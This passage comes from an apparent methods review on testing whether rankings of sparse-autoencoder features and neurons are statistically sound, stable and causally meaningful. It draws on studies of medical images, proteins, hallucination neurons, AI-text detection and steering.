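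Shuffling whole families weakens the test because the number of families limits how many ways the labels can be assigned. With three articles about Turkey and three about other countries, there are only 20 ways, so no feature can have a *p*-value below 0.05. For matched pairs, the right shuffle swaps the two labels within a pair.

In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) trained SAEs with 8,192 features on three image models, using 6,713 retinal photographs of 3,358 patients, most of whom contributed both eyes. For each of seven diagnostic labels, Sharma listed the 20 features that predicted it best, then counted how many were also among the 20 best predictors of being 60 or older. Each of 1,000 shuffles gave patients one another's age and sex, and shuffling by patient rather than by image kept both eyes of a patient together.

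| Image model | Features shared with the age list, all seven labels | Average in shuffles | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| RETFound | 14 | 1.5 | 0.001 |
| DINOv2 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.013 |
| Dual-IFM | 20 | 1.0 | 0.001 |

If every feature were equally likely to reach a list, chance would produce only about 0.3 shared features per model. The shuffles gave a higher figure, probably because features that fire often are more likely to reach any such list, whatever the label. A researcher who relied on the simple calculation would have set too low a threshold for treating overlap as more than chance.

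A significant overlap between the lists doesn't mean that the models use age to diagnose disease. As Sharma points out, shuffling also breaks the real link between age and disease. Shuffling the labels of texts likewise breaks their link with length, topic and style, so a feature that only tracks length can easily pass the test. When the researcher knows of such a factor, one remedy is to shuffle labels only among texts that are similar in that respect, such as texts of similar length. A feature that only tracks length will then score about as high with shuffled labels as with the real ones.

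Related samples should also stay together when a researcher splits the data into one part for choosing features and another for testing them. Proteins with a common ancestor often have similar structures, so a classifier can do well on a new protein just by recognising its family. Yu and Olson grouped proteins whose sequences were at least 30% identical and put each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. They compared this with random splits, using AUROC, the same measure as the AUC described earlier. The results for classifiers built on SAE features from their protein-design model were:

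| Block of the model | Random splits | Relatives kept together |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.717 | 0.599 |
| 8 | 0.759 | 0.699 |
| 12 | 0.877 | 0.817 |

At block 6, AUROC lost more than half of its advantage over guessing, which scores 0.5. At block 12, the best classifier's AUROC fell by 0.06. That drop is uncertain on its own, because the results with related proteins kept together had a standard deviation of 0.10 across the five test sets. But across all the study's models, blocks and datasets, AUROC fell in 13 of 14 comparisons and stayed the same in the other. The Mann–Whitney tests on single features treated every protein as independent, so the count of 340 significant features is probably too high.

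### Whether the same features return

A feature can pass a permutation test even if its exact rank depends on a few texts. Bootstrapping measures how much the ranking depends on which texts were sampled. The researcher draws as many texts as the collection contains, with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. They recompute the ranking on this resample and repeat the whole process several hundred times. A feature's inclusion rate is the share of resamples in which it ranks within a chosen cutoff, such as the top 50.

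Any given text is missing from about 37% of bootstrap resamples, so a feature whose score depends on a single text can have an inclusion rate of at most about 63%. Related texts should again stay together, which means drawing whole articles or prompts. Bootstrapping also makes nearest-neighbour estimates of MI too high, because copies of a text have the same activation and label, so each copy's nearest neighbours share its label. Drawing half the texts without replacement avoids the copies.

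*Steering grids* used 500 resamples for its main layer. All 12 features of most interest were in the top 50 in every resample, but some of their ranks varied widely.

| Feature | Inclusion in top 50 | 95% range of rank |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of mind | 100% | 1–2 |
| Wonder and the cosmos | 100% | 3–22 |
| AI self-disclaimer | 100% | 8–17 |

Placing all three features in the top 50 is well supported, at least for these prompts, but ranking either of the last two above the other is not. The resamples drew single answers instead of whole prompts, so the ranks would probably vary more with new prompts.

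Data from another source is a harder test. Sharma took the ten RETFound features most strongly linked to glaucoma in the first collection of photographs and tested them on a second collection, PAPILA, which was not in the SAE's training data. Nine were still associated with glaucoma in the same direction. However, the strongest age feature in the first collection became one of the strongest glaucoma features in PAPILA, where the healthy people are younger than the patients. Bootstrapping PAPILA alone would not have revealed this, because nearly every resample would contain the same age difference.

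### The hallucination-neuron diagnostics

Another way to measure stability is to compare whole lists by their Jaccard overlap, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of ten that share five features have an overlap of 5/15, or 0.33.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, used this measure to check an earlier claim that a few neurons are associated with a language model's false answers. They asked the model Gemma 3 4B each question ten times and kept only questions that it answered correctly every time or never. They then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart from 348,160 neurons. The classifier had an L1 penalty, which pushes most weights to exactly zero, and the neurons with non-zero weights formed the list. Their checks gave these results on three sets of questions:

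| Questions | Neurons selected | Correlation above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | Average bootstrap overlap | Also selected with an L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open (web searches) | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a close substitute that was not on the list. Some correlation will appear by chance among so many neurons, but even with only 500 texts, and values spread evenly around a mean, the highest chance correlation would be about 0.2. An overlap of 0.47 means two lists of ten typically share about six neurons. The overlap figure is rough because Cavus and colleagues used only five resamples.

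The last column reflects how each penalty divides weight among similar neurons. An L1 penalty adds up the absolute sizes of the weights, and an L2 penalty adds up their squares. Suppose two neurons are identical and the classifier needs a total weight of 1. Under L1, weights of 1 and 0 give the same penalty as 0.5 and 0.5, so small chance variations in the data can determine which neuron stays on the list. Under L2, weights of 1 and 0 give a penalty of 1, but equal weights give only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so the classifier splits the weight equally. A neuron with 20 near-duplicates therefore gets only a small part of the weight and can fall far down the L2 ranking.

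As guidelines, Cavus and colleagues suggest concern when more than about 30% of the selected neurons have a close substitute, when bootstrap overlap is below 0.7, or when the L1 and L2 lists share less than half their neurons. All three lists meet all three conditions for concern, although BioASQ's bootstrap overlap is only just below 0.7.

The lists still predict well on new questions, with an AUROC of 0.974 for BioASQ and 0.811 for TriviaQA, though only 0.628 for NQ-Open. In a separate test, the classifier trained on NQ-Open reached 0.809 on BioASQ, even though the two lists had no neuron in common. A good score on new data is therefore evidence that a list contains information about the label, but not that these particular neurons are the ones that represent it.

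### More texts and different selection rules

A larger sample usually makes selection more stable. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (Blicharz and Grunwald, 2026) also uses an L1 penalty to select neurons, in this case ones that distinguish AI-written from human text. BERT is an older language model with 12 layers, and the "neurons" are the 9,216 entries of its internal states for one summary token across those layers. The study repeated the selection 15 times at each sample size. The table shows the average Jaccard overlap between the lists, with the average number of selected neurons in brackets.

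| Texts | AI text from GPT-4 | From GPT-2 | From Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.43 (9) | 0.29 (3) | 0.14 (2) |
| 2,000 | 0.51 (29) | 0.46 (20) | 0.47 (21) |
| 3,500 | 0.62 (51) | 0.53 (49) | 0.55 (42) |
| 5,000 | 0.68 (65) | 0.58 (70) | 0.61 (57) |
| 7,500 | 0.75 (80) | 0.68 (103) | 0.72 (88) |

Part of this increase probably occurs because larger draws share more texts. Two random draws of 7,500 from the 10,000 available texts have about three-quarters of their texts in common. Lists from separate samples would probably agree less. With 500 texts, the same setting selected no neurons, so every list was empty and the recorded overlap was 1.0. Researchers should therefore report the length of the lists along with their overlap.

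Blicharz and Grunwald also compared L1 selection with a ranking that scores each neuron separately. From this ranking they kept neurons that had an AUC above 0.7 or below 0.3 and passed a Mann–Whitney test with a Bonferroni correction. The Jaccard overlap between the two selections was only 0.05 to 0.19. Some of the disagreement comes from the different lengths of the lists, because for four of the six text generators the AUC rule selected 238 to 784 neurons and L1 selected only 58 to 74. But for GPT-2 the lists had 86 and 85 neurons and still shared at most 27.

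The AUC rule keeps every neuron that predicts well on its own, including near-duplicates. L1 selection adds a neuron only if it improves on those already chosen, so it may keep one that predicts poorly by itself. The AUC rule suits a researcher who wants to find every neuron associated with a label, while L1 selection is better for building a small detector.

Blicharz and Grunwald also tested how much information lay outside the L1 lists. A classifier restricted to the 45 to 62 most consistently selected neurons was 86.5–97.2% accurate, depending on the generator, compared with 90.5–98.8% for one that used all 9,216. They then replaced the selected neurons' values with averages and ran the full classifier again. Its accuracy fell by 1.06 percentage points for Cohere and by at most 0.11 for the other five generators. A neuron's absence from such a list is therefore weak evidence that it is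 unrelated to the label.

### Features that are informative only together

Scoring features one at a time can miss combinations of features that together indicate a concept. For example, a set of 400 texts might contain 100 about the country Turkey, 100 turkey recipes, 100 other recipes, and 100 texts about something else. One feature responds to the word "turkey" and another to cooking.

| | Fires on texts about Turkey | Fires on other texts | MI with "about Turkey" |
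|---|---|---|---|
| Word "turkey" | 100 | 100 | 0.311 bits |
| Cooking | 0 | 200 | 0.311 bits |
| Both features together | – | – | 0.811 bits |

A text is about the country exactly when the word feature fires and the cooking feature does not. Together, the two features remove all uncertainty about the label, which is more than the sum of what each removes alone. But a ranking by signed score would put the cooking feature at the bottom. In the extreme case, a label applies when exactly one of two features fires. If the two features fire independently of each other, each on half the texts, each has zero MI with the label, though together they determine it.

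Testing every pair takes a lot of compute, since 16,000 features form about 128 million pairs, and the correction for chance must cover all of them. A classifier with an L1 penalty can find combinations like the one with cooking, because it can give the word's feature a positive weight and the cooking feature a negative one. It can't find the "exactly one" case without extra inputs, because no weighted sum of the two features can express that case.

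### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting can cause a ranking to miss features related to a concept. Suppose a feature fires on 60 of 100 Turkey texts and none of 900 others, which gives it an MI of 0.230 bits. If a larger SAE instead has three features, each firing only on its own 20 of those 60 texts, each has an MI of only 0.069 bits. All three could fall below a cut-off, although together they contain at least as much information about the concept as the single feature.

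Absorption leaves gaps in a general feature. A "Turkey" feature might fire on most texts about the country but not on those about Ankara, because an "Ankara" feature fires there instead. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the model's internal state for a text about Ankara is the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length 1, one for Turkey and one for capital cities. Two general features would reconstruct the state with an activation of 1 each, a total of 2. A single Ankara feature that points halfway between the two vectors can do it with an activation of √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty is lower.

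Absorption mainly lowers recall. The missed texts are systematically those with a specific feature of their own, often for the best-known examples of the concept. A researcher who sees a "Turkey" feature fail to activate on a text about Ankara could wrongly conclude that the model does not associate Ankara with Turkey.

### Matching several features to one concept

The remedy for both problems is to choose features as a set. Klotz and colleagues do this with a greedy method, which makes the best available choice at each step:

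1. Start with all the texts that have the concept's label.
2. Choose the feature whose firings best match these texts, using an *F*-score.
3. Remove the texts on which that feature fires.
4. Choose the feature that best matches the remaining texts, and continue in this way.
5. Stop when another feature would no longer raise the F1 of the whole set, or when the set reaches a maximum size.

The set counts as firing when any of its features fires. This example illustrates the method with invented features, 100 Turkey texts and 900 others, and uses ordinary F1 at each step.

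| Feature | Turkey texts | Other texts | F1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish politics | 50 | 10 | 0.63 |
| Turkish government | 48, all shared with politics | the same 10 | 0.61 |
| Turkish food | 30, none shared | 5 | 0.44 |
| Istanbul | 12, of which 2 shared with politics | 0 | 0.21 |

The two features with the highest individual scores are politics and government, but government adds nothing to what politics already covers, so their joint F1 is still 0.63. The greedy method also begins with politics. It then removes those 50 texts, which leaves government with nothing to match, so it chooses food next. Politics and food together cover 80 Turkey texts with 15 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.82. Adding Istanbul raises the F1 to 0.88.

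Klotz and colleagues tested four kinds of SAE on two image collections and found that sets of up to three features consistently matched human-labelled concepts better than the best single feature. Part of any such match is luck, because a larger SAE offers more features to choose from, so they subtract the score that the same method achieves with an untrained SAE. For a single concept, another baseline is to run the method with shuffled labels. This baseline is less strict because shuffling removes any link with the concept, while an untrained SAE still responds to real differences between images and can weakly follow a concept.

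The method cannot use the fact that a feature is inactive as evidence, so it would miss the combination of an active feature for the word "turkey" and an inactive cooking feature. It also relies on the labels, so if half the texts labeled Turkey are about football, the set may well include a football feature.

Researchers can handle near-duplicate features by clustering them. They compute the normalised MI (the square-root version) between each pair of features on the list and group the pairs with high values. In the example, the politics and government features have a normalised MI of about 0.95, so the list can show one and mention the other. Clustering is especially useful when a ranking covers many layers, because a concept can produce similar features at several depths.

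But clustering doesn't group the features of a split concept. The politics and food features never fire on the same text, and their normalised MI is only about 0.01, so clustering by shared information would keep them apart. Features separated by absorption have the same problem. A researcher who wants the whole concept needs the greedy method or a classifier, and clustering can then make the result easier to read.

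### Retraining the SAE

All these checks vary the texts or labels but keep the features fixed. But SAE training starts from random values, and a second run on the same data can produce different features, as Delisle and Tan found. A "Turkish politics" feature that ranks first in one run might be replaced by two narrower features in the other.

A ranking from a single SAE also reflects that SAE's size and design, not only the language model. *Steering grids* cites a 2025 result by Leask and colleagues that no basic set of features stays the same across SAE sizes. The best size depends on the design. For one collection of bird photographs, Klotz and colleagues found that features matched the labelled concepts best with 256 features in one kind of SAE, 512 in another and 2,048 in a third.

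To check whether the top features depend on the particular SAE, the researcher can rank the features of a second SAE for the same layer, ideally one that differs only in its random starting values. Two features match if their decoder directions are nearly parallel or their activations on the same texts are highly correlated. The researcher can then report how many of the top features have a match. If training a second SAE takes too much compute, a published SAE of another size can partly substitute, though some mismatches will come from feature splitting.

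Another useful check is to compare the F1 scores of each SAE's best set on new texts. If the features differ but the sets perform equally well, the concept is recoverable from both SAEs, which differ only in how they divide it into features. Ranking the model's own neurons avoids this variation, because retraining the SAE doesn't change them.

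## Checking what the top features mean and do

A feature that passes a permutation test and keeps its rank under resampling is associated with the label in the texts the researcher collected. These results don't show what the feature responds to or whether it affects the model's output. To test that, the researcher can read texts, edit them to change the model's input, or intervene to change the feature itself. Each method gives stronger evidence than the one before because the researcher controls more.

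### Reading more than the strongest examples

Researchers often name a feature after reading the texts that activate it most strongly, but those texts can be unrepresentative. Suppose a supposed "Turkey" feature fires on 1,000 texts in a large collection:

| Activation | Texts | About the country | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 5 to 10 | 130 | 110 | 85% |
| 2 to 5 | 250 | 125 | 50% |
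| Below 2 | 600 | 120 | 20% |

The top 20 texts are all about Turkey, but only 375 of the 1,000 texts are. The weaker activations might come from texts about roast turkey or neighbouring countries. Counting only activations above 5 would raise precision to 87%, but it would miss 245 of the 375 Turkey texts.

It is safer to read a random sample from each activation band, mixed with texts that don't activate the feature, without seeing the activations. Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. Even if all ten texts sampled from a band are about Turkey, the true share could be as low as about 74%.

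Reading the texts that activate a feature also can't show which relevant texts it misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for such misses with newly written texts. For each feature, they collected 15 short snippets that activated it, including the ten that did so most strongly, and had a language model write ten similar texts. A feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it. They gave the language model no description of the feature, because in early trials automated descriptions made the new texts less likely to activate it. They think some descriptions were too general, which is a reason not to rely on published descriptions alone when naming a ranking's top features.

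In an SAE with about a million features, 1,347 of the tested features had very high interpretability scores. Of these, 82 fired on five or fewer of ten new texts, including 23 that fired on two or fewer. Some of the 82 may have fired so rarely by chance, since a feature with a true sensitivity of 70% would fire on five or fewer texts about 15% of the time. Chance is a poor explanation for the 23, because the same feature would fire on two or fewer only about 0.2% of the time.

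Human judges rated 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for other real examples, so the texts themselves did not cause the failures. Most interpretable features passed the test, but it excluded features that fired too rarely to supply 15 snippets and features that often stopped firing when Tian and colleagues shortened the text. These exclusions left only 2,061 of the 10,000 sampled features.

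A feature can have high sensitivity but low recall for the researcher's concept. The "Ankara" feature might fire on every new text about Ankara and still miss 90% of texts about Turkey. The test also needs near misses, such as texts about Greek food or a Thanksgiving dinner, to show whether the feature fires when it shouldn't.

### Editing only the concept

A feature can fire on new texts about a concept because of something that usually accompanies the concept. A stricter test is to change only the concept in a text and check whether the feature's activation changes in the right direction.

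Klotz and colleagues did this with images. An image generator changed one attribute of a bird, such as turning a plain breast into a spotted one, or removed one kind of object from a scene. They checked the edits with a classifier and by eye. For each pair of images, they recorded whether any of the features matched to an attribute fired before and after the edit. Their score is

score = Δ(added) − Δ(removed)

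where each Δ is the share of images on which the matched features fire after the edit minus the share before it.

Suppose that in 100 pairs of images, an edit changes a plain breast to a spotted one. If the "spotted" features fire on 10 of the original images and 60 of the edited ones, Δ(added) is 0.5. If the "plain" features fire on 70 originals and 30 edited images, Δ(removed) is −0.4. The score is Δ(added) − Δ(removed), which is 0.9 out of a possible 2. Features that fire equally often before and after the edit score zero, and features that change in the wrong direction score below zero.

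Untrained SAEs scored close to zero, as they should. Among trained SAEs, those that matched the labels better did not always respond better to edits. For one kind of SAE on bird photographs, the match improved up to 2,048 features, but the response score peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. Across all the SAEs, the two scores rose together for birds. For everyday scenes, their correlation was about zero when several features could represent a concept and negative when only one could. These results compare whole SAEs, so they don't show how often a single top-ranked feature fails.

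Text is harder to edit cleanly. Changing "Ankara raised interest rates" to "Athens raised interest rates" changes the country, but it also changes a word, so a feature for the word "Ankara" would pass the test. The researcher needs several pairs that express the same change in different words, including some that name neither country nor city. Irrelevant edits, such as changing a date, show whether the feature also responds to unrelated changes. Recording the size of the response also helps. Klotz and colleagues record only whether a feature fires, so they would count a drop from 10 to 1 as no response.

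### Inserting and removing cue words

A researcher who suspects that a feature follows particular words can test those words directly. In the test of supposed reasoning features described earlier, Ma and colleagues placed three cue words at the start of ordinary text, spread them through it or replaced random words with them. Adding "wait" to a news story doesn't turn it into reasoning, so a true reasoning feature should barely respond. Many of the features became more active.

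Insertion alone can still miss a feature that depends on vocabulary. These invented features all fire on 90% of worked solutions and 5% of ordinary texts, so a ranking would treat them alike:

| Feature responds to | Solutions, cue words removed | Ordinary text, cue words inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Cue words | 5% | 85% |
| Reasoning | 85% | 10% |
| Cue words in a mathematical context | 20% | 15% |

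The last feature passes the insertion test because ordinary text lacks the mathematical context. Removing the cue words from the solutions shows that the feature depends on them.

Inserting or removing words can make a text read oddly, which may itself change activations. Making the same edits with unrelated words that are about as common provides a control. For countries, removing the name is more informative than inserting it. Inserting "Turkey" into a recipe makes the text partly about Turkey, so even a feature for the country itself could reasonably respond.

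### Ablation and its controls

All of these tests concern the information a model encodes, which Antverg and Belinkov distinguished in 2021 from the information it uses. They could usually set about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 of multilingual BERT to zero without affecting the output.

To ablate an SAE feature, the researcher encodes the model's internal state, sets the feature's activation to zero, decodes the result, and puts it back into the model. The decoded state differs from the original even if no feature changes, because the SAE's reconstruction is imperfect. The right baseline is therefore a run that uses the reconstruction with every feature left in.

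The controls should be random features from the same layer with similar firing rates and activation sizes. Zeroing a feature that fires on half of all tokens changes the model's state 50 times as often as zeroing one that fires on 1%, so a frequent feature could have a larger effect than a rare control just because it fires more often. Several controls are needed to show how much their effects vary. If the selected feature has a larger effect than all of 19 controls, the *p*-value is 0.05.

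The hallucination neurons show why controls matter. Cavus and colleagues set the selected neurons to zero or doubled their activations, and measured the share of questions that the model answered correctly:

| | Gemma 3 4B, general knowledge | MedGemma 4B, biomedical |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 49.6% | 48.6% |
| Selected neurons set to zero | 47.2% | 47.7% |
| Selected neurons doubled | 49.0% | 46.7% |
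| Random neurons from the same layers | 48.2% | 50.4% |

Zeroing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points on general knowledge and 0.9 on biomedical questions. Both drops were statistically significant, and Cavus and colleagues conclude that these neurons have an effect beyond that of random ones. But the significance test compared zeroing the selected neurons with leaving the model unchanged, not with zeroing random neurons. Zeroing random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on general knowledge and raised it by 1.8 points on biomedical questions, a change twice as large as the selected neurons caused there.

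The direction of the effect is also unexpected, since removing neurons that caused false answers should have raised accuracy. Some of the removed neurons may be associated with correct answers, because the selection kept every neuron with a non-zero weight. The intervention may also have damaged the model in general. Cavus and colleagues did not test for this, and they name such a test as the most important follow-up.

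The direction of a feature's effect can't be inferred from its meaning either. In the stereotype study by Tumurchuluun and colleagues, most features with descriptions matched their social category. The researchers then ablated features one at a time and measured stereotyping on a separate benchmark. Ablation reduced measured bias in 62.5% of cases with one set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, but in only 43.4% with another set for the same model. For disability, ablation increased bias on average with the first set and decreased it with the SAEs for Gemma-2-9B.

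Most single effects were weak. Reductions were statistically significant in 9.6% of the tests for the first Llama set and in 1.8% to 4.3% for the other three sets of SAEs. At the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce about 2.5%.

A feature may be important even if ablating it has no visible effect, because other features may compensate. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* suppressed three features linked to a small model's philosophical style by subtracting their directions. Subtracting one at moderate strength left recipes and car-repair instructions intact, but when all three were subtracted at that strength, some answers were laid out like recipes with meaningless codes in place of ingredients.

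This happened in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when random directions distorted the model's state by the same amount. Five other sets of three features, matched for the size of the push, produced none in 360 attempts. The size of the disturbance alone is therefore unlikely to be the cause. However, four of the seven answers came from a single recipe prompt, so the evidence is narrower than the counts suggest.

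Researchers should also measure behaviour they did not mean to change. In Upadhyaya and Sikdar's multilingual study, ablating features tied to one label also disturbed the language the models answered in.

### Features that respond and features that produce

The "primary" feature described earlier detects the word "primary" without making the model write it again. Detecting the word helps the model predict the next one, which may well be "school". Arad and colleagues call features of this kind input features, and those that raise the probability of related words output features.

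Their output score is cheap to compute. They give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly boost one feature. Of the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder direction promotes most, they take the one that the model now ranks highest. With *r* for that token's rank, *p* for its probability and |*V*| for the number of tokens in the vocabulary, they calculate

(1 − *r*/|*V*|) · *p*

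and subtract the value without the boost. No labelled texts are necessary.

Discarding features with an output score below 0.01 removed about 60% of them. The average number of related tokens in each steered text then rose by about 0.4, from a starting value between 0.5 and 0.6. Discarding the same number of features at random brought no significant improvement. On the AxBench test of steering, where the maximum score is 2, filtering nearly doubled the score in one layer, from 0.29 to 0.55. Asking for the concept in the prompt still worked better, scoring 1.08.

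The output score measures whether a feature promotes its own tokens, which may have nothing to do with Turkey, so it doesn't replace the ranking. A sensible order is to rank features by association, discard those with low output scores, and check that the remaining ones promote words related to the concept.

The interpretability of an SAE's features only weakly predicts how well they steer the model. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models and scored each SAE for interpretability and steering. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was about 0.30. Ignoring ties, this means that the more interpretable of two SAEs also steered better about 65% of the time. When Wang and colleagues considered only the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, the correlation disappeared.

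### What steering can reveal about a label

Steering can also show that a label taken from a feature's strongest examples is incomplete. *Steering grids* examined a feature whose top examples were disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". The study added the feature's direction at different strengths while asking the model about itself:

| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
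|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Adding more of the feature made disclaimers rarer, which suggests that it does not simply produce them. At +500, the model often made remarks about being deep in contemplation instead. The study concludes that a label taken from top examples describes what accompanies the feature at its usual activations, not what its direction does at other strengths.

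This result is limited by the quality of the text, since only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 without steering. A standard check for broken text flagged none of the answers at +500 because it detected repeated single words but not repeated phrases. A similar feature in another model, Gemma-2-2B, gave a cleaner result. Subtracting its direction lowered the share of answers with disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% and raised the share written in a collective "we" voice from 5.6% to 100%, while most of the text remained fluent. The study screened the first model's 50 top-ranked features and found no further convincing case. It attributes this to the text already breaking down at the strengths that change the model's style, so the lack of further cases doesn't show that such switches are rare.

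### Testing the set or the order

The country study by Khanuja and colleagues provides evidence that a set of features selected by MI can change a model's output as intended. They asked models for creative writing and compared two methods, steering the model towards a country and writing "I am from" that country in the prompt. Two language models judged which text reflected the country better, and a comparison counted as a win only if both chose the same text. In the best of six combinations of model and SAE, steering won 48% of the comparisons, lost 24% and tied 28%.

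| Country | Steering alone: wins, ties, losses | Steering plus the country prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 19, 3, 3 | – |
| Egypt | 5, 9, 11 | 13, 7, 5 |
| Israel | 5, 10, 10 | 9, 10, 6 |

Steering alone lost to the prompt for Egypt and Israel. With only 25 comparisons per country, losses this large could easily occur by chance if the two methods were equally good, but both results are far below the average. Adding the country to the prompt turned both into net wins. Khanuja and colleagues suggest that the features contain relevant knowledge but don't specify these countries well enough on their own.

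The choice of steering strength may make the overall result look better than it is. The strength used for each country was the lowest at which steering scored higher than the explicit prompt and the text stayed fluent. If it was chosen on the same prompts used for the comparison, the test favoured steering.

Even a perfect result would provide little evidence about the ranking within the set, because MI only determines which features go into the steering vector, while the activation difference sets their weights. If the features with the highest and lowest MI in the set swapped ranks, the vector would be the same. To test the order, a researcher would have to steer with features from different parts of the list and keep the steering strength equal.

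Liu and colleagues came closer to such a test by keeping the top 50 features and replacing the next 50 with random ones ranked between 50 and 150. In 32 attempts, some of these mixed sets steered better than the original top 100. A few such results would be likely even if all the sets were equally good, but a precise ranking should have made them rare. Adding more features also stopped helping after a point and sometimes made steering worse.

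Their results also allow a direct comparison of the two measures in this ranking. The table shows the percentage of successful outputs when they selected features by each measure separately:

| Model and task | No steering | Mean difference | MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, knowledge conflicts | 38.1 | 68.5 | 69.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, sentiment | 38.2 | 59.7 | 65.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, detoxification | 62.8 | 80.8 | 76.6 |
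| Gemma-2-2B, knowledge conflicts | 41.1 | 58.5 | 59.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, sentiment | 38.5 | 46.9 | 44.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, detoxification | 62.5 | 73.8 | 71.3 |

Each measure performs better three times, so neither is reliably better for steering. Replacing some of the selected features with others whose directions were similar to those of the top features raised the average success rate in all 24 combinations of model, task and selection method, by up to 4.5 points. One explanation is feature splitting, which can leave useful parts of a concept low in the ranking.

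Antverg and Belinkov tested the order of the rankings more fully by changing neurons from the top of each ranking down, from the bottom up, and at random. They shifted neurons towards their average for another grammatical value, such as from masculine to feminine, instead of setting them to zero. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 neurons in the Probeless ranking kept the word but changed its gender in 37% of predictions, while setting the same 50 to zero never did. Changing neurons from the top down always worked better than changing them at random, and changing them from the bottom up had no effect.

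This is good evidence that the top of the list matters more than the bottom, but weaker evidence that Probeless is the best ranking. The size of each shift was proportional to the difference in means, which Probeless also ranks by, so its top neurons received the largest changes.

### When a ranking needs no causal test

A researcher who only wants to describe or detect a concept can reasonably skip interventions. A detector works if it fires on the right texts, whether or not the model uses the feature. Ablation also has no bearing on the claim that a feature fires more often on texts about Russia than on other texts, because that claim describes the data.

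Tests on new and edited texts are still necessary. A detector that depends on the word "Turkey" will fail on articles that use "Türkiye", and a description based on 20 extreme examples may fit few of the feature's other activations. A study that set out only to describe features still makes a causal claim if it concludes that a model uses a feature to answer questions about Russia, or that removing the feature would change the answers.

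### What to report with a ranking

Alongside the details of the texts, labels and pooling, a reported ranking should include:

- the exact score, with its reference mean, MI estimator and type of label (all groups or one-versus-rest)
- the cut-off and the number of features that passed it
- each feature's layer, index, activation difference and MI
- each feature's number of firings, precision, recall, and average and largest activation
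- the results of permutation and bootstrap tests, and which texts stayed together in them
- near-duplicates among the top features
- example texts from several activation bands, and the share of new examples and near misses on which the feature fires
- responses to edited pairs and to inserted or removed cue words
- for any intervention, its strength, its effect, the effect of matched random features, and the quality of the resulting text
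- if there was no intervention, a plain statement that the ranking shows association only
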